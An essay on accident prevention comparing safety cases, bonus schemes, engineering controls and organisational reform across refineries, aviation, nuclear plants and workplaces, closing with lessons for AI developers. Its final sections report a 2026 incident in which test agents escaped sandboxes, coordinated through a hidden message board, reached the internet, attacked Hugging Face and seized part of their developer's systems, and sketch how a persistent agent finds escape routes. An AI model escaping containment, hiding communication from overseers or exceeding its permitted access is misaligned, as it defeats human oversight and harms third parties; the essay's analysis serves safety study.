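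It is hard to tell whether safety cases have prevented accidents. Britain introduced them for every offshore installation, which left no similar group for comparison, and other changes it made after the Piper Alpha disaster, such as rules on emergency valves for pipelines, could explain any improvement. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson found plenty of advice on how to write a safety case but little evidence that writing one makes a system safer. She also worries about confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

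Regulations can lead an organisation to produce a safety case without doing the search for hazards that the document is supposed to record. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

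California has a simpler law for ordinary workplaces. Since 1991 every employer there has had to run an injury prevention programme, which includes finding and correcting hazards, investigating injuries, training workers and putting someone in charge. A 2012 evaluation by John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research institute RAND found that injuries fell by more than 20 per cent after inspectors cited employers for failing to carry out specific parts of the programme, such as training workers or investigating injuries. The evaluation found no such benefit when inspectors cited employers only for not having a written programme, which was a much more common citation.

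The 20 per cent figure may be too high, because some of these workplaces, like some of the veterans' hospitals, may have been recovering from an unusually bad year. But the contrast between the two kinds of citation fits the Nimrod case. How well these laws work seems to depend on whether the regulator checks what people do or only what they have written. Checking practice takes more time and expertise, so a government that adopts such a law to save on inspectors may get very little from it.

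### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit after maintenance and overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. One instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum and poured out of the top of its open stack. Its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people, many of them in temporary offices nearby, and injured about 180.

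A year earlier, the refinery had done well on its main measure of safety, the rate of recorded injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that the site's 2004 rate was the lowest in its history and well below the industry average. Three workers died there in separate accidents that year, but a few deaths barely change a rate made up mostly of cuts, sprains and falls.

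By the board's account, about half of the site's bonus scheme depended on reducing costs and about a tenth on safety, with the injury rate as the largest safety component. Repairing the tower's instruments would have increased costs without improving the injury rate, but a manager might have done well on both measures by postponing the repair and telling people to hold the handrail.

The board concluded that BP's senior executives had left the refinery vulnerable by cutting costs and investing too little. The executives had asked for a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999 and another for 2005. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the board also blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, writes that BP had cut several thousand American jobs, after which many experienced engineers left.

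The Baker panel was more cautious about the role of money. It examined all five of BP's American refineries and found weak attention to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. But it said it did not have enough information to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. The two accounts are compatible, because executives who set a cost target and check the injury rate for signs of trouble can leave a refinery short of maintenance without deciding to make it less safe.

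The panel wanted a significant part of refinery managers' pay to depend on process safety, using measures such as overdue inspections as well as past accidents. Shortly before the explosion, consultants had surveyed the refinery's workers and found that many feared a catastrophe and thought managers rewarded production and staying within budget above all else. Nobody's bonus depended on this safety climate survey, even though it revealed a danger that the injury rate had not.

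An engineering change could also have saved lives. Connecting the drum to a flare would have burned off much of the vapour, whatever had caused the overflow. OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but dropped the citation in a settlement. Federal law also required the refinery to manage its own process hazards, but OSHA had not made planned inspections there to enforce that law. The board's findings therefore count against the regulator as well as the bonus scheme.

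BP later added many procedures for managing risk. Dekker reports that by 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the company was warning that it had "too many risk processes" and that they had become too complicated to manage.

### Injuries that nobody records

A bonus for a low injury count gives workers, as well as managers, a reason to keep injuries out of the records. Suppose a crew of 20 will share a bonus if it records no injuries that quarter. A worker who sprains a wrist in the last week can report it and cost the whole crew the bonus, or say nothing. Employers can also lower the count by drug-testing anyone who reports an injury, or by giving an injured worker a desk job so that the injury does not count as lost time.

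The US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. More than a third said they had been pressured to undertreat workers to hide or play down an injury. About two-thirds had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. Practitioners with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not isolate the effect of safety bonuses. In 2012 the office found little research on whether such bonuses reduce injury reporting, although several experts thought they did.

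Dekker cites a Finnish study of construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In construction, fewer reported incidents were associated with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). A death is much harder to hide than a sprain, so low counts may have meant that people were not reporting problems. Dekker describes this as a comparison of building sites, but deaths are so rare on any one site that such a strong correlation more likely comes from totals for many sites or for whole years. In that case, other yearly changes, such as in the amount of building work, could explain part of the correlation.

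Outside scrutiny can affect reporting without affecting safety. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers comply more closely with the rules for reporting safety events but did not change how much care they took. A regulator that treated the resulting increase in recorded events as a failure would encourage the station to report less.

Paying managers for working alarms and completed repairs would avoid some of these problems. Managers could still record repairs that nobody had done, but inspectors can check such claims by testing an alarm, which they can't do for a sprain that was never reported.

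## What engineering fixes achieve

The best argument against the systemic view is that engineers have made some dangerous activities much safer without first reforming the organisations involved. Airlines still compete on price and pilots still make mistakes, but airliners now rarely fly into mountains. Equipment can also outlast changes of management, as the 737's new rudder valve did, and researchers can often measure its effect. On this view, an organisation should buy all the good devices available before it tries to change its culture.

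### Ground-proximity warnings

In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. This was a controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle.

The FAA required airlines to fit a ground-proximity warning system, which measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm if the ground is getting closer too quickly. NBAA, the trade association for American business aviation, reports that fatal crashes in which pilots unknowingly flew a large passenger aircraft into the ground fell from about 3.5 a year before the requirement to about 2 a year soon afterwards. The alarm may not account for the whole drop. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA also ordered an incident-reporting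 system and new requirements for what pilots and controllers do during certain approaches.

The altimeter points straight down, so it gives little warning of a steep slope ahead. The American Airlines 757 that crashed near Cali in 1995 had this older system, and the crew got only about 12 seconds' warning. Engineers then added a map of the world's terrain and obstacles, so the newer system can compare the aircraft's position with the ground ahead.

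Two FAA-commissioned studies of past accidents concluded that the newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of them. Potter (2006), an FAA official, reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no American-registered aeroplane with the system had crashed through controlled flight into terrain. AeroSafety World (2009) reported the same for aircraft worldwide with a working system.

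That perfect record has since ended. In 2010 a Polish Air Force jet carrying the country's president crashed near Smolensk in Russia after its crew kept descending despite repeated warnings. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit a mountain in Indonesia after the captain switched off the device's warnings, apparently because he thought its map was wrong. The device worked both times, but avoiding the crash still depended on the pilots responding to its warnings by climbing.

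Terrain crashes are still much rarer than they were. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* puts the accident rate at a seventh of its 1998 level, with almost 99 per cent of flights now carrying some form of terrain warning. NBAA (2026) puts the fall for airlines at 98 per cent over two decades. Flying also became safer in other ways. According to Werfelman's *Steady Improvement* (2024), the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades, or about a 75 per cent fall over two decades. Terrain crashes seem to have fallen further than this overall risk. Satellite navigation spread during the same years and probably helped, but the warnings plausibly explain much of the difference.

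Business aviation has done less well. NBAA counts 38 turbine aircraft in such accidents from 2017 to 2025, with 114 deaths. It is now asking pilots what affects whether they comply with the warnings.

This success does not show that blocking pathways one at a time works, because a terrain warning is a class-wide control. Leveson found seven plausible explanations for the wrong entry in the flight computer at Cali. A terrain warning can help with all seven, and with a crew that misreads an altimeter or gets lost in cloud. It depends only on where the aircraft is and what lies ahead, so its designers did not need to list the reasons a crew might fly towards a mountain.

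### Ranking accidents by type

The newer warning system was a priority of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. After several crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The airlines' trade association, Boeing and the pilots' union had founded a joint safety group in January 1997 (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). Industry and government then combined their efforts in CAST.

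The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks types of accident by their share of the total risk of death. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one planeload, and a crash that kills half counts as half. Counting accidents alone would give a runway accident with no deaths the same weight as a crash into a mountain. The 65 accidents covered add up to 13.9 planeloads, so the average accident killed about a fifth of the people aboard.

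For the worst types of accident, specialists reviewed past cases, listed what had gone wrong, and scored possible remedies on how many of those accidents they would have prevented and how practical they were. The team's approach was roughly the one Paté-Cornell took with the Shuttle's tiles, but with many more accidents to learn from. Flight into terrain was the leading cause of death when the team first met. Potter reports that loss of control had replaced it by 2006.

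The risk of death on American commercial flights reportedly fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits this entirely to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's measures. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", as does NHTSA (2016).

The 83 per cent figure also depends on which years are compared, because one large crash can account for most of a year's deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* shows one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so the figure cannot come from comparing those two years alone.

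| Years compared | Deaths per year, before | Deaths per year, after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 with 2004–2008 | 159 | 18 | 89% |
| 1997–2000 with 2004–2008 | 28 | 18 | 36% |

These figures are deaths rather than risk per flight, but they show how much the starting point matters. The earlier period in the top row includes 1996, when 380 people died and the public demanded action. Some improvement after such a bad year was likely anyway.

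The long-term trend also accounts for some of the fall. If the risk would have halved in ten years without the team, it would have dropped from 100 to 50, but it dropped to 17. The team and other factors specific to those years would then have removed about two-thirds of the remaining risk. MIT News reported figures showing that deaths per passenger boarding fell by about half worldwide between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, which is close to the assumed trend. But foreign airlines adopted some of the same measures, including terrain warnings, so the worldwide trend does not show what would have happened without the team. I think the team deserves credit for a substantial part of the improvement, though nobody can say how much.

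The team is itself a systemic arrangement, so it would be odd to credit its results to engineering rather than organisational change. Competing airlines share safety data through it, employees voluntarily report their own mistakes, and the pilots' union helps choose the remedies. It can produce a list of fixes for almost any kind of accident. For this to work, the airlines needed somewhere to cooperate, though they could remain just as interested in profit.

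### Why airliners became reliable

The FAA expects manufacturers to show that a system whose failure could destroy an airliner will fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing one such system for that long would take more than 114,000 years. Manufacturers therefore test the parts and calculate the system's failure rate from theirs, multiplying the rates of parts that back each other up.

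The sociologist Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this calculation should not work. Parts may not fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so one flock may hit both engines. Tests also differ from real flights in ways that might matter. Engineers test engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon, and specialists still disagree about the species, number and speed of the birds. These small uncertainties are tolerable in most engineering, but not when engineers claim a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

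Yet airliners do turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that the industry actually relies on experience, which it builds up in three ways:

- **Designs change slowly.** Manufacturers have refined the same basic aircraft for about 70 years. Military aircraft used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before airliners did.
- **Fleets fly many hours.** Thousands of nearly identical aircraft spend much of each day in the air, so rare faults appear.
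- **People investigate failures and remove the causes.** After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that metal had cracked near the corners of openings in the cabin. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and later airliners have rounded windows.

How useful it is to fix a specific part depends on how long the design stays in use and how many aircraft fly. If a manufacturer replaced its design every few years, a lesson about a particular row of rivets would soon be useless. If only a few aircraft flew, the rows of rivets might not crack until the design was nearly obsolete.

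Concorde broke with this pattern. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed, in Paris in 2000. Ordinary jets of the time had roughly one fatal crash per million flights, or fewer. At that rate, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 5 per cent at most. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it fits Downer's view that Concorde was much less reliable than aircraft with a longer history.

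His account is the strongest reason in this section to take event-specific measures seriously. It describes an industry that removed accident pathways one by one until few common ones remained. The risk of death has halved about five times in 50 years, a fall of roughly 97 per cent, although better training, air traffic control and weather forecasting also contributed.

Engineering fixes accumulated in aviation partly because of systemic factors, which are conditions of the industry as a whole. Someone has to pay for investigations, publish the findings and resist the temptation to redesign everything. Searching an ocean floor for wreckage can take years. Airlines also lose customers if people think their aircraft are unsafe, which gives manufacturers a reason to delay promising innovations.

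Changing a design gradually doesn't guarantee safety. The 737 MAX was a revision of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world, yet its new software caused two crashes. Regulators who judge a new design by its predecessor have to identify which changes affect safety.

### Technologies without a long record

Nuclear reactors lack such a record. About 400 were operating before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Downer calculates that even if they had all run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be about ten times too few to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. The reactors also differ in type, generation and local adaptations, so a lesson from one may not apply to another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. If such differences make the accidents irrelevant to other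 reactors, then the accident-free years at those other reactors are equally poor evidence about a new design.

Nuclear engineers also learn from incidents, including minor ones, but they depend more on tests and models than aviation engineers do, and should expect more surprises. Downer suggests that governments prepare for meltdowns as well as try to prevent them, for instance by planning larger evacuations and reconsidering whether to build several reactors close together.

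The same reasoning applies to any technology that is new, rare or quickly redesigned. Engineers cannot gradually remove accident pathways that have not yet appeared, and a catastrophic first failure is an unacceptable way to find one. This weakens the case for relying on event-specific measures, but it doesn't prove that changing the organisation will work. When accidents are too few to test an engineering fix, they are also too few to test an organisational reform. The reasoning favours measures that limit harm even if nobody has predicted the pathway, along with introducing the technology slowly enough to learn from minor failures.

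### One hundred studies of workplaces

Ordinary workplaces have enough injuries for researchers to compare different kinds of safety measure. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent accidents, published up to July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 tracked accidents over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies high quality and a quarter moderate.

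The results below are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.5 means roughly half as many injuries if injuries are uncommon. The range in brackets shows the uncertainty.

| Measure | Odds ratio | Time followed | Strength of evidence, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Up to 1 year | Strong |
| Combinations aimed at both workers and the organisation | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | Up to 1 year | Moderate |
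| Group discussions, in one company | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 1 to 3 years | Limited |
| Teaching | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Up to 1 year | Limited |
| Physical training | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | Up to 1 year | Limited |
| Enforcing safety laws | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 1 to 3 years | Moderate |
| Coaching leaders to improve safety climate | Not combined; little to moderate effect | Up to 1 year | Limited |

Two studies of loggers in West Virginia illustrate the contrast between changing equipment and training workers. Where companies replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines, the odds ratio for injuries was 0.27. A separate programme of training, site visits and incentives had an odds ratio of 1.00, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit.

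Engineering controls plausibly work best when workers don't have to decide to use them, but the evidence is mixed. Two hospital studies found that needle injuries fell by 51 and 80 per cent after the hospitals introduced safer devices and took the old ones away. At a Texas hospital that left the old devices available, injuries fell by 22 per cent. However, when the reviewers combined the studies that tracked injuries over time, automatic controls showed no advantage, with a ratio of 0.58 against 0.55 for controls that needed some action.

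The large figure for engineering is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from only two studies, which had comparison groups but no random assignment, and their results differed considerably. The one randomised trial of safer needles gave a ratio of 0.72, with a range from 0.29 to 1.83. In New York, leg burns fell sharply after firefighters got new protective uniforms, but head burns, which the uniforms could not prevent, fell by 40 per cent as well. Something else must have made fires less dangerous or firefighters more careful.

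Engineering studies also tend to count only the injuries that the device targets. Hospitals that introduced safer containers for used needles cut injuries from containers by about 82 per cent, but injuries from all sharp objects fell by only about 15 per cent. In the simple model, the containers had a high e, because they prevented most of the injuries they targeted, but a low s, because those were less than a fifth of all sharps injuries. A training programme that reduced every kind of sharps injury by 15 per cent would prevent just as many injuries, although it would look far weaker in the table.

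The review by Dyreborg and colleagues also doesn't show that engineering is better than changing an organisation's culture, because it included no study of a change in safety culture. It did include a few studies of safety climate. The best one, Zohar's first trial with supervisors, had an odds ratio of 0.25 for minor injuries. That effect is as large as the combined effect for engineering, although it comes from a single trial.

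The review's main conclusion is that measures at the level of the group or organisation work better than those aimed at individuals. The reviewers' summary, Sociology Lens' *If you want to prevent accidents at work*, recommends thinking about "social, cultural or organizational aspects" before the individual. But the review classes machine guards and safer needles as organisational measures because employers introduce them, so much of the evidence for organisational measures is evidence for better equipment.

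Some cheap measures that needed no new equipment also worked well. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways to reduce accidents among its drivers. The odds ratio was 0.53 for small group discussions, 0.60 for driver training, 0.72 for a group bonus and 1.39 for a safety campaign, though chance could explain the campaign's result. The discussions may have worked because the company had agreed to follow up the drivers' suggestions. The bonus may have reduced the reporting of accidents as well as the accidents themselves.

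Finland offered farmers cheaper insurance if they made fewer injury claims. Claims for shorter absences fell, but claims for injuries that kept people off work for 30 days or more did not. Farmers may have stopped reporting some minor injuries, which would explain this pattern. However, the researchers would then have expected claims for injuries with no lost days to fall the most, and they did not.

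### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists usually rank measures in a hierarchy, with the most reliable at the top. Suppose a furniture factory uses a flammable glue:

1. **Elimination:** design the furniture so that it needs no glue.
2. **Substitution:** use a glue that does not burn.
3. **Engineering controls:** enclose the gluing machine and extract the vapour.
4. **Administrative controls:** train the staff and limit how much glue they keep nearby.
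5. **Personal protective equipment:** give them flame-resistant clothing.

Measures near the top of the hierarchy are meant to rely less on people doing the right thing every day. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that their findings agree with the hierarchy. The evidence supports its broad message, because engineering did better than teaching in most comparisons.

The review cannot rank all five levels of control because it puts elimination, substitution and guards in one category. It also counts surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' uniforms as engineering controls, although most people would call both protective equipment. Yet one of the largest effects in the review came from protective equipment, the lowest level. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours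 and stayed low for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain a 93 per cent fall.

The Norwegian case suggests that how well a measure works depends on whether people use it reliably. Automatic equipment is one way to achieve that, and strict enforcement is another, as long as managers maintain it.

The hierarchy of controls has no obvious place for systemic measures such as a slower timetable or a new reporting line. Many would count as administrative controls, which rank near the bottom, yet they can determine whether a company pays for the controls near the top. For example, a factory manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's costs may prefer a training video to a new gluing machine.

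### Controls that need no list

Many of the best measures in the hierarchy are class-wide controls, which work in several ways:

- **Safer materials** leave less to go wrong. The plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate by the tonne, although it needed the chemical only as an ingredient. A plant that makes a chemical like this only as fast as it uses it has little to leak, whether the cause is water, corrosion or sabotage.
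- **Interlocks** prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. A microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door, whatever their reason for opening it.
- **Separation** keeps people or hazards apart. The temporary offices at Texas City would have been safer further away, whatever had ignited.
- **Containment** holds in whatever escapes. About half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no comparable building.
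- **Lifeboats** and other means of escape save people after everything else has failed.

A company that cannot foresee how a fire will start can still store less fuel. Controls like this weaken the argument that a company should change its organisation because nobody can list the pathways to an accident. Engineering controls may also be the better choice against catastrophes, because a company can test an interlock today but cannot observe whether an organisational reform has made a rare disaster less likely.

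Class-wide controls can also be too weak. The containments at Fukushima leaked after the tsunami cut off power and cooling for longer than the designers had planned. Some dangers, such as a hospital giving the wrong diagnosis, have no obvious barrier. And managers can switch a control off to save money, as they did with the refrigeration at Bhopal.

### Starting from the hazard

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for designing such controls. Unlike a fault tree, which starts from an accident, STPA starts from a hazardous state, meaning a condition that could lead to an accident in bad enough circumstances. Analysts then ask how people and machines could let the system enter that state, even if no part breaks.

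The bow doors of the Herald of Free Enterprise make a short example:

1. **Name the hazard.** The ship is moving at sea with her bow doors open.
2. **Turn it into a constraint.** The ship must not pick up speed unless the doors are shut.
3. **Draw who controls what.** The captain orders the ship to sail, the assistant boatswain closes the doors, and the company sets the timetable. Analysts also mark what each of them can observe. The captain could not see the doors and had no signal from them.
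4. **Find the unsafe actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone omits it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. Here the captain might sail with the doors open, or the crew might stop closing them while a gap remains.
5. **Ask why each could happen.** The captain may assume that silence means the doors are shut. A lamp may show the position of the switch instead of the doors. The timetable may leave too little time to check.
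6. **Write requirements.** Sensors on the doors themselves could limit the engines' power until both doors are shut. The company could also require a spoken report before every departure and allow time for it.

The limit on the engines works whether the assistant boatswain is asleep, ill or busy elsewhere. Designers can derive it from the second step without knowing why the doors might be open. A ship has only a handful of hazardous states like this one, so they are much easier to list than the pathways leading to them.

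STPA only partly solves the problem of incomplete lists. Analysts can miss some causes in the fifth step, and they can also miss a whole hazard. If they consider only a ship's doors, they will not find the danger of overloading. Comparisons with older methods have mostly counted the causes analysts find, which doesn't show how many accidents STPA prevents.

The choice between fixing equipment and changing an organisation is partly artificial, because the same analysis can lead to a sensor, a rule for the crew and a longer stop in port. Leveson extends the diagram to the company's managers and the regulator, because they too can allow the ship to sail in a dangerous state.

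### How fixes fail

A fix can fail because it is weaker than its designers think. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines. The aircraft glided for several minutes before the crew could restart them. Having four engines protects very well against a fault in one, but hardly at all against something that affects all four. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators therefore predict the benefits of backup parts imperfectly.

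Warnings can fail because people stop believing them. Potter reports that when the NTSB asked for terrain warning equipment in helicopters, the FAA first wanted to check that the equipment suited helicopters, because false alarms would reduce its benefit. Helicopters often fly low on purpose, and a pilot who hears an alarm on every landing will learn to ignore it.

Worse, a fix can create a new pathway to an accident. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. In July 1915, the passenger ship Eastland rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The ship was already unstable, and its owners had just added more lifeboats and rafts, which people had demanded after the Titanic sank. The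 extra weight high up made the ship easier to tip over.

Such cases do not show that fixes usually do more harm than good, because the accidents a fix prevents go unnoticed. A stronger cockpit door may have prevented several hijackings, but people know only about the one crash it made possible. Engineers have to compare the risk a fix removes with the risk it adds, and the added risk is harder to estimate because the new arrangement has no history. Perrow's objection that safety devices add parts applies most strongly to this added risk.

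A part meant to limit the harm from a meltdown caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966. The reactor used liquid sodium as a coolant, and its designers worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. They put a cone there to spread the fuel out, and late in the project they covered it with zirconium plates as an extra precaution. The flowing sodium tore a plate loose and carried it to the openings where coolant entered the core. Two fuel assemblies overheated and partly melted.

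Radiation alarms went off in the reactor building, and the operators shut the reactor down. The building contained the radioactive material, although nobody had designed it specifically for an accident caused by a loose plate. Finding the cause, cleaning up and replacing the fuel took almost four years.

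## Does the argument hold for AI developers?

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also work with new designs, and they replace those designs much faster than reactor builders do. If Downer is right about airliners, these companies cannot rely on removing one fault at a time. Some AI researchers argued years ago that the field should also work on systemic factors. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or computer code. In 2026, agents being tested entered the computer systems of real organisations, so there are now cases to check the researchers' argument against.

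### Research that fixes no particular failure

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that research can make AI safer even if the researcher can't name a specific failure it fixes. They were mainly concerned with existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. If reviewers ask every researcher to show how a project directly prevents a particular failure, they will favour problems with simple causes and turn down work on conditions that contribute to many failures indirectly.

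The paper lists these conditions:

- the safety culture of the people who build AI
- the cost of adding safety features
- the quality of monitoring tools, since operators who get too many alarms start to ignore them
- inspection and preventive maintenance
- the safety team's staff, computing power and budget for data
- incentives, such as whether researchers get credit for safety work that does not make AI more capable
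- the awareness and judgement of leaders
- pressure to produce and to compete
- social pressure, rules and regulations
- design principles, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs

The last item is really a class-wide control. An agent without permission to send emails cannot send a harmful one, whatever its developers think about safety. Better monitoring tools are also engineering measures. The list therefore supports a broad range of measures, and reforming a company is only one of them.

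Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. If p is the chance of success, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. A systemic measure that removes 20 per cent of the risk adds only about a tenth of a nine, so a company would need about ten such measures, each removing a fifth of the remaining risk, to gain one nine. Few of the organisational changes tested in factories and hospitals did much better than 20 per cent, so for a catastrophe that must never happen, they can only supplement strong barriers.

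The argument also makes weak research harder to reject, because almost any project might indirectly improve the field's culture or understanding. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly address this by asking whether research improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. This test excludes work that mostly makes AI more powerful, but it does not show which of two indirect projects will prevent more harm.

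They also quote a claim that fixing safety culture is the most important way to prevent accidents. The trials in hospitals and factories do not support a claim that strong.

Hendrycks later put the approach into a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which teaches the accident models of Perrow, Rasmussen and Leveson. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His central claim is that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on who uses it, where, and under what rules. This is a good reason to look beyond the model, but developers can do that without a change of culture, for example by limiting where people may use a system.

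### Lessons from older disasters

Two papers from 2026 compare AI companies with organisations that had disasters. Barkett and colleagues, who took Challenger and Boeing as models, think that four conditions behind those accidents also exist in AI development:

1. **Production pressure.** Companies and countries are racing each other, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
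2. **False assurance.** A model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, and the company treats this as a reason to trust the next, more capable model.
3. **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in different departments, so a warning may not reach anyone who can act on it.
4. **Weak oversight.** Companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety rules.

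Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. As a test, Barkett and colleagues propose that a company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting should relax them after a competitor's move. Researchers could compare the date of each revision with the dates of both kinds of event, although companies do not always make their reasons clear.

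AI companies also know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They employ safety teams and publish research on how their own products might fail. This may help, but engineers who understand drift still need the authority to stop a release.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are more sceptical of treating AI as unprecedented. They reject the focus on existential risk that motivated Hendrycks and Mazeika, and they think most disasters came from known hazards. Their six lessons include warnings about constant rush, the suppression of bad news, and the mistaken belief that safe parts make a safe system. They see that last mistake in AI companies that treat a good safety-test score as evidence that a product will be safe in use.

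One of their examples is an American program that chose patients for extra medical care, using past spending to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it. Replacing the spending figure would be an event-specific fix. Requiring someone outside the team to question every indirect measure like this could catch similar mistakes in other programs.

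Yet Kroll and colleagues warn managers against installing a safety culture like software. Culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but does not ensure that anyone takes them. A culture may let a junior engineer object to a test, but whether the test stops depends on whether the company has agreed beforehand to treat such an objection as decisive, even when it loses something by stopping.

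Appointing an official critic has a similar weakness. In experiments on team decisions, a person assigned to argue the other side had little effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was only a procedure. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them from reaching the internet or each other. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

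OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the warnings that preceded the incident. In late May an internal team saw agents using a shared service to leave each other messages, and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity made that service fail. The security team closed a known route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading this response did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

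By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face over the next few days. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, after agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

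The incident fits the systemic argument because the repair in early July blocked one pathway while others stayed open, and because a warning inside the company did not reach the people who needed it. If the May report had automatically stopped the tests until someone explained it, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face in July. Such a rule would not require anyone to guess which route the agents would take next.

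The incident also supports the case for engineering controls. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI therefore already had a class-wide control but was not using it in these tests. It had reduced its safeguards to get an accurate measurement, whereas managers at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration to save money. In both cases, people in the organisation decided whether a good control was working.

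### When the hazard searches for a way out

An AI agent may try one approach after another until something works, so blocking one pathway may reduce the risk of an accident less than it would in a steel structure.

Suppose a sandbox has ten weaknesses, and a long-running agent has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is 99.9 per cent. If engineers repair one weakness, the chance is still 99.8 per cent, and if they repair five, it is about 97 per cent. By contrast, in a plant with ten rare and equally likely pathways to an accident, blocking five would halve the risk.

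These numbers are invented, but the July repair had a similar result. Event-specific fixes do little against a model that keeps searching for a way out unless they close nearly every route. A control that works regardless of the route, such as a computer with no network connection, would do better. So would training that makes the model less likely to search.

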